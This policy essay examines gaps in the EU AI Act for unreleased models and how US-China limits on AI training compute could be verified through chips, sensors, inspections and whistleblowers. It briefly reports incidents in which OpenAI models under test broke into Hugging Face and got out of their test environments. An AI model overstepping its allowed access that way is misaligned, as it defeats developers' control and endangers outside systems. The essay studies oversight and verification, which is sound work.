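Both companies were testing their models when the incidents happened, and the act contains two exclusions for that kind of work. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of AI models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* reads these provisions together to mean that the act regulates only models on the EU market. An analysis on the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about unreleased models and calls this a structural gap in the law. Its author thinks legislators had a finished, unchanging model in mind.

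The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The AI Act gives this some support. Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development, and the recitals recognise that systemic risk can arise throughout a model's lifecycle. The law firm Freshfields notes that, under the Commission's guidelines, this lifecycle starts at the first large training run and the model counts as the same one from then on. On this reading, a company that releases a model in the EU also has to answer for how it managed the model's risks before release.

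The exclusion in Article 2(8) also covers only testing done before a model reaches the market, so it would not apply to tests of a model that Europeans could already use. At least one of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. If any of the others were already available in the EU, the Commission would have a much easier case over those.

A weaker argument is that a test that accidentally reaches the open internet counts as "testing in real world conditions", which the last sentence of Article 2(8) brings back under the act. Such an accident does not fit well with the act's definition of this testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data.

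The Commission's legal position therefore seems strong for models already on the European market, reasonable for models released after an incident, and weak for models that a company never releases. No court has ruled on any of this yet.

### Models that never go on sale

A company can benefit from an unreleased model by using it to write software or speed up research, and METR's reviews of Anthropic in 2026 were partly about the risks of such use. Apollo Research, a British organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that the exclusion in Article 2(8) covers only the time before any deployment, inside or outside the company. On this reading, the exclusion would end once staff were using the model for real work.

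Even so, the duties for general-purpose models might not begin. The act applies to AI systems that a company puts into service, including for its own use in the EU, but the relevant provision for general-purpose models mentions only placing them on the market. A developer in California could argue that a model it uses only in its own offices meets neither description. The Commission's guidelines count some internal use as placing a model on the market, and a recital in the act states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Recitals help judges interpret a law but cannot override its articles, so the question remains open.

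The 1963 test ban left a similar gap, and the nuclear powers that signed it moved their testing underground. Rules tied to release could likewise lead an AI company to keep its strongest model for internal use, if it decided the model was worth more that way than on sale under supervision. The incentive is weaker than it was for nuclear weapons, which governments did not need to sell. An AI developer that keeps its best model to itself gives up revenue and may fall behind a rival that sells one.

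The reason for the gap is different, however. The act regulates the EU's internal market, so its duties for models begin when a product enters that market, and it tries not to burden science before then. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their frontier models. Legislators could have covered research without making the rules too hard to check, because a developer has detailed records of its own tests and the Commission's evaluators could ask for them. The European gap is therefore poor evidence that rule-makers leave out what they cannot observe.

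### Acting before the science settles

Defenders of open-ended duties can point to how the Commission has already used its powers. It demanded information from developers within three weeks of gaining those powers, and by October it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that no benchmark had predicted. If legislators had waited for a validated measure of loss of control, the Commission would have had no right to ask. The Commission can also fine a company for answering incompletely, as California complains that OpenAI did, even if the company's model was not dangerous.

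A broad duty is also enough to deal with gross failures. If a company had never considered whether a model could leave its test environment, or had ignored clear signs that it was doing so, the Commission could show negligence from the company's own records. Judges routinely assess negligence by comparing a factory's precautions with those of a careful competitor.

The objection is much stronger when a company has tested its model and judged the result acceptable. Neither the act nor the Code sets a jailbreak success rate above which a developer is in breach. The Commission could argue that the state of the art was a lower rate, and the company could reply that its rivals did worse. A court would have no agreed scale for choosing between the experts, and a company that wanted to obey the law could not know beforehand how much safety it required.

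The Commission's preference for dialogue eases this problem for companies, since they can ask what the AI Office expects before they commit themselves. But it moves the working definition of safety into private conversations, so outsiders could no longer tell whether two companies had met the same standard or one had negotiated a looser one. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups have urged EU leaders to back full enforcement. A published decision against either company would give the others a worked example of what counts as inadequate, which they now lack.

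Such decisions could build a definition case by case, as courts have done with negligence. This takes years and works best when mistakes are survivable and happen often enough to provide cases to judge. The European experience so far suggests that a regulator can start an investigation without a measurable definition of safety, but it has not yet shown that a regulator can win a contested case over a model whose developer did the required tests.

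## Verifying limits on training compute between the United States and China

The European Union counts training compute only to decide which AI models need closer attention. Some writers want the United States and China to limit it, or at least to tell each other before using a lot of it. An inspector can count chips and the hours they run, but cannot measure safety this way. The two governments would not have to agree on what a safe model is, as long as both believed the danger was likely to come from large training runs.

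### Calls for a pause that rivals can check

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems, and warned that people might lose control of AI that could design its own successors. Anthropic thought a slowdown would probably be good if it worked. Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the company's conditions that well-resourced laboratories in several countries stop on the same terms and that each be able to verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic conceded that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer who secretly carried on could take the lead. An account from Fudan University in Shanghai stresses that a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without making anyone much safer.

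In July, employees of rival companies jointly asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would make it possible to control the speed of AI research as it becomes automated. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,386 signatures, including those of Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. It does not call for a slowdown yet, so people who disagree about whether one is necessary could all sign it. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reports an early count in which roughly 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement.

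Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all slow down, but a company that slows down alone risks losing. Verification helps only if it detects a rival's cheating soon enough for a laboratory that has stopped to restart before it falls far behind.

Critics objected to these proposals for several reasons. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, thought the letter played down the danger. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) pointed out that a 2023 call for a pause had come with warnings of disaster, and that humanity had survived the three years since. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry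 should police itself when Amodei's own company was winning the race. Goldstein doubted that China would take part, since it is determined to erase the American lead in computing power. An analyst quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) called Anthropic's proposal strategic marketing and said that tracking private data centres and research around the world is far harder than monitoring nuclear facilities.

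A pause is harder to verify when computation is harder to track, and the difficulty of tracking it depends heavily on how much computation the agreement tries to limit. A company's motives for proposing a pause do not affect whether anyone could verify it.

### Declaring a run or banning it

Daley examines a fairly modest agreement. The United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation on the chips the agreement covered. Such a run would be illegal unless its owner had declared it and allowed monitoring, but there would be no cap on its size. National laws would make laboratories, cloud companies and owners of large clusters keep records that reveal tampering. A joint technical secretariat would compare these records with inventories of chips and could ask for access to a site if the two did not match. The two governments would agree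 beforehand on what counted as a significant breach and on its consequences.

Such an agreement would give warning without slowing either country down. Daley thinks both governments might want such warning if neither expected a small lead to last, because a surprise could force either into an expensive emergency response. If a lead in AI would bring lasting dominance, the leader would have little reason to take part. This is a serious limitation, because some of the people most worried about the race believe the first country to build very powerful AI could keep its advantage.

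*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft by researchers at MIRI, proposes much stricter limits. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the European limit, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a monitored site. The United States and China would lead the coalition and press other countries to join, because otherwise the next-closest country might catch up within a couple of years.

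Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. Under these limits, the developer of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, could keep using it but could not legally train another on that scale. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

### From chips to days

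The time t that a training run needs to reach a limit of L operations is

t = L ÷ (n × r)

where n is the number of chips and r is the number of useful operations each performs per second. A reasonable value of r for an H100 is 4 × 10¹⁴, about 40% of its peak speed, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. With 1,000 chips, 10²⁴ operations take 10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The table repeats the calculation for other clusters and limits, assuming that each chip works equally efficiently in all of them.

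| Chips | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 495 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

An unmonitored cluster of 16 chips would take five years to reach the draft's threshold for banned training, although it could finish a run large enough to need approval in under three weeks. A very large data centre could cross the ban threshold overnight, so periodic visits or a complaints procedure that took weeks would be useless there. Daley notes that if monitors discover a run only after someone has trained and copied the model, the information comes too late to serve as a warning. He therefore wants chips to report during training, a fast way to challenge suspicious activity, and penalties that begin with closer inspection or loss of market access.

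The limit also determines how large a cluster a violator would have to hide. Completing 10²⁶ operations in three months takes about 32,000 H100s, and a site that size would be hard to keep secret. Completing 10²⁴ in the same time takes about 320 H100s, which would cost around $10 million at 2025 prices. The analyst's objection is therefore much stronger against the lower limit.

The American and Soviet governments chose a 150-kiloton limit that seismologists could monitor, but it hardly slowed their weapons programmes. In 1996, negotiators banned even explosions too small to detect, partly because tests that small would matter less. A lower limit on AI training compute would be safer, but inspectors would have to find smaller clusters, and nobody can say with confidence that a model trained just below the detection threshold would be harmless.

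### How a fixed limit ages

Better training methods and data weaken any fixed limit, as they do the European one. Suppose that they multiply what a given amount of training can achieve by a factor g every year. A run at the limit L will then match a model that would take C operations with today's methods after

t = ln(C ÷ L) ÷ ln(g) years

The value of g is uncertain, so the table uses three assumed rates. The middle column shows how long it would be before a legal run of 10²⁴ operations could match DeepSeek-R1, which took four times as many. The last column shows when an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could match today's 10²⁴ run in 30 days.

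| Yearly improvement | Legal run matches DeepSeek-R1 | Sixteen chips match today's 10²⁴ run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 years | 5.9 years |
| 3 times | 15 months | 3.7 years |
| 10 times | 7 months | 1.8 years |

AI may be raising the rate. Anthropic reported in June that the length of tasks that models can reliably complete was doubling every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. Larger training runs account for some of that progress, so the figure is not a measure of g, but it gives little reason to assume a slow rate.

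The two governments could lower the limit as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10²² after three years, and 1,000 H100s could perform that many in 26 hours. Inspectors would have to look for smaller clusters every year.

Scher and colleagues would instead slow the improvement itself by banning research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They would check this ban through interviews, whistleblowers and similar means. But a better training method may be a few pages of mathematics, and no instrument can measure that kind of research. Their numerical limit would therefore depend on a second rule that is almost as hard to check as the ban on germ weapons.

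Compute limits also miss improvements that need no new training run. Daley notes that a model can gain abilities when its developer lets it use more computation to reason about each question. He still defends training compute as a warning sign for the near future, because a large run needs chips, power and coordination, and leaves evidence before the model is finished. His declaration rule would go out of date as fast as a ban, but it would be easier to update, because lowering the threshold for declarations adds paperwork, whereas lowering a ban's threshold would prohibit more models that companies want to build.

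### Six ways to check

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a country's declared computation is what the country says it is, and that the country is not running large amounts of undeclared computation in known or hidden data centres. They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle accomplish both tasks alone. The third column of the table is based on what each layer observes.

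| Layer | What it observes | What it could expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records that chips keep of their own work | Models, data and code, if the features are insecure | Some are common, but they need much better security |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The same data, if the device leaks | Some could fit existing chips; the strongest need new hardware |
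| Analog sensors | Physical signs of activity, such as power use | When and how hard a site is working | Technical problems remain |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know | Other secrets, unless the programme is narrow | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Employees' answers | Other secrets that come up in questioning | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, human sources, hacked computers | Far more than the agreement covers | In use |

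Several layers of verification help because a cheating government would have to get past all of them. If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of missing a violation, all three would miss it only one time in eight. The layers that depend on people are less independent than they look, since a government that can frighten employees out of reporting a violation can probably also coach them for interviews.

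Governments could also use those layers soonest. Baker and colleagues say their effectiveness is unclear, because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A defector exposed the Soviet germ weapons programme, but only 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature. The technical layers would be more precise, but Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could evade them until researchers make substantial progress.

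The layers also do not fit the stricter draft very well. Baker and colleagues designed them for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. For example, 3,000 H100s working for three months could perform about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is close to the European limit but nine times the draft's limit.

Finding hidden chips is a separate problem from monitoring known ones. Scher and colleagues propose tracing existing chips through sales records, power consumption, intelligence and surprise inspections, and tracking new ones from the factory. Few companies can make advanced chips, which makes tracking easier, but any inventory would go out of date quickly. Goldstein writes that total AI computing capacity has grown by more than 300% a year since 2022. At that rate, a complete inventory would cover less than a quarter of the world's capacity a year later.

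### What a chip could prove

A government might accept monitoring if a chip could show how much computation it had done without revealing the model being trained.

1. The manufacturer builds a secret digital key into each chip and makes the chip refuse to run altered control software.
2. During training, the chip regularly calculates a fingerprint of the code, the data and the unfinished model. The fingerprint is a short number that changes if any of them changes, but nobody can work backwards from it to the originals.
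3. The chip signs each fingerprint with its key, along with a count of the operations it has performed. The owner gives these signed records to the joint secretariat and keeps everything else.
4. The secretariat picks short segments of the run at random. The owner repeats them on a small cluster that both sides guard, and the secretariat checks whether the new fingerprints match the old ones.

Inspectors would need to repeat very little of the work. If an owner had falsified 5% of the segments, inspectors who checked 60 at random would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one false segment. If a run of 10²⁴ operations had 10,000 equal segments, repeating 60 of them would take about 11 days on 16 H100s. The same calculation does not always give exactly the same result, because chips working in parallel may add numbers in a different order. The secretariat would have to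 allow for these differences without letting a cheater exploit them.

A zero-knowledge proof could replace the repeated work with a mathematical guarantee that the run had the properties its owner claimed. With present methods, proving this for a large training run would take far more computation than the run itself, so these proofs are more practical for small claims, such as the claim that a list of signed records adds up to less than the limit.

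Proving that a training run was declared accurately does not show that the chips did nothing else. Inspectors would also have to account for the cluster's total capacity, perhaps by comparing its power use with its declared work. Ten thousand H100s can perform about 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. If inspectors could not account for 10% of that from the power readings, the unexplained capacity would be enough for a banned run every month, as would 1% of the capacity of 100,000 chips.

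Both governments must also trust the hardware. American companies design many of the leading AI chips, so China would have reason to suspect a hidden flaw that lets American intelligence forge or read the records, and the United States would have similar doubts about Chinese chips. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning finished chips and comparing them with the published design, but nobody has yet worked out how to do this reliably. Attaching a separate device that both sides have examined would avoid some of the problem. Both sides could also trust the readings from the neutron detector for Soviet missiles, but inspectors used it to check only one fact about an object they could stand next to.

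Verifying limits on training compute would not show that a model was safe. Baker and colleagues say that governments need a separate analysis to decide whether a technical rule addresses the danger they care about. The same verification tools could still help enforce a safety standard if researchers ever agree on one, because fingerprints can show that the model a tester examined is the one the developer trained.

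### How better monitoring can increase doubt

Daley's main argument is that the familiar problems of verification make each other worse. The argument begins with the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves the other government less certain of its compliance. Politicians and officials who dislike the agreement then use that uncertainty to demand stronger proof, which requires more access and so increases the fear of spying.

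AI could speed up this loop. Software that can spot an illegal training run in monitoring data can also extract secrets from reports that look harmless. Regular totals of chip use could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a pattern of failures could show how reliable a country's computers are. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and shipping records, these data might reveal when a new model is due. A government also has to consider what future AI systems might learn from the data it hands over today. In Daley's view, a technically better monitor can therefore leave less room for agreement.

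The history of nuclear testing only partly supports this. In the 1980s, American officials responded to doubts about Soviet yields by demanding instruments beside the explosion. But in the early 1960s, better seismology helped reduce the American demand from about 20 inspections a year to seven, although the talks still failed. The loop of rising demands seems most likely where opponents of an agreement can always think of another way to cheat and nobody can show how well it would work.

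Daley wants inspectors' questions to be "filterable", meaning that the answer about compliance can be separated from everything else an inspector might learn. The inspected country must also be able to check what the monitoring system collected, kept and passed on. A promise that inspectors will ignore what they should not see would not be enough. Before installation, technical experts would test how much information the system leaked when someone repeated a question many times or combined the answers with other information.

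A rival learns little from a single report that a site stayed below the limit last week, but could work out from a year of such reports from every site when each laboratory trains its models. Daley cites research that measured and reduced this kind of leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but calls it conjecture that a whole system could withstand a hostile state. Filtering also cannot control what intelligence agencies learn from other sources.

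His second remedy is to test monitoring methods jointly before either government commits to a position. Experts from both countries would agree on the kinds of cheating to test, disclose who funded the work, repeat each other's experiments and publish margins of error. A trusted panel could keep the most sensitive methods secret but release its conclusions. Opponents could still object to an agreement, but would find it harder to present an untested way of cheating as proof that verification was hopeless.

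The scientists who designed the network for the 1996 test ban worked in roughly this way, and a joint experiment in 1988 let Americans and Soviets measure each other's explosions. Daley admits that the scientists took two decades, which is far too slow for AI. He suggests short rounds of testing that could begin with separate national or unofficial exercises. This seems more useful than waiting for a perfect monitor, because even a failed trial would show both governments how large a hidden training run they could expect to miss.

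Official cooperation between the two countries is at a much earlier stage. In September the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline lets each government choose what to report and gives the other no way to check those reports.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that the delay would last at least six weeks while the company improved its security and the model's alignment. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, would move from November to January, according to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six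 weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

An outsider can check very little of this. Only Anthropic's internal plans could show that the run was due to start in November. Satellite images or power readings would not show that the run hadn't started, because the same chips could be serving customers or running experiments. The announcement also gave a date but no amount of computation, so nobody outside could say when a large experiment would count as pretraining. A promise to do no run above 10²⁵ FLOP before January would have been easier to check, given access to the company's records. The purpose of the delay is even harder to verify, because Anthropic has no unit in which to report an improvement in alignment or security.

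Evaluators working inside Anthropic could do better. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called them the key step for making promises about pace verifiable. They could compare the schedule for Anthropic's chips with what the chips did, and ask employees whether anyone had started the run under another name. They would still depend on access that Anthropic can withdraw.

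In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks his group's model slightly underestimates the effect. Much of the progress continues during the delay because Anthropic's other research does. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Lifland expects this waiting period to have a larger effect if the company maintains it, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all office work by about four. But to verify it, an inspector would have to know which model each research team was using and for what.

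Amodei prefers a rule under which the government would block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap is easier to state because it is a number, while Amodei's rule would require regulators to judge whether the safety improvements were good enough. To enforce a cap, regulators would still need to distinguish research from customers' work on the same chips, which is one of the problems that Baker and colleagues are trying to solve.

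Amodei and Lifland also disagree about whether the United States needs China's agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei argues that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Amodei puts the lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so on Lifland's view an international agreement is probably necessary.

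Anthropic could delay its own training without a system for verifying compute limits because it asked for nothing in return. If it had asked a Chinese company to wait the same six weeks, each would have needed to know that the other's chips were not training a new model. METR's staff could perhaps have told Anthropic's American rivals whether Anthropic had kept to the delay. But the Chinese government would have had little reason to believe them, and the US government would have had no equivalent of METR inside the Chinese company.
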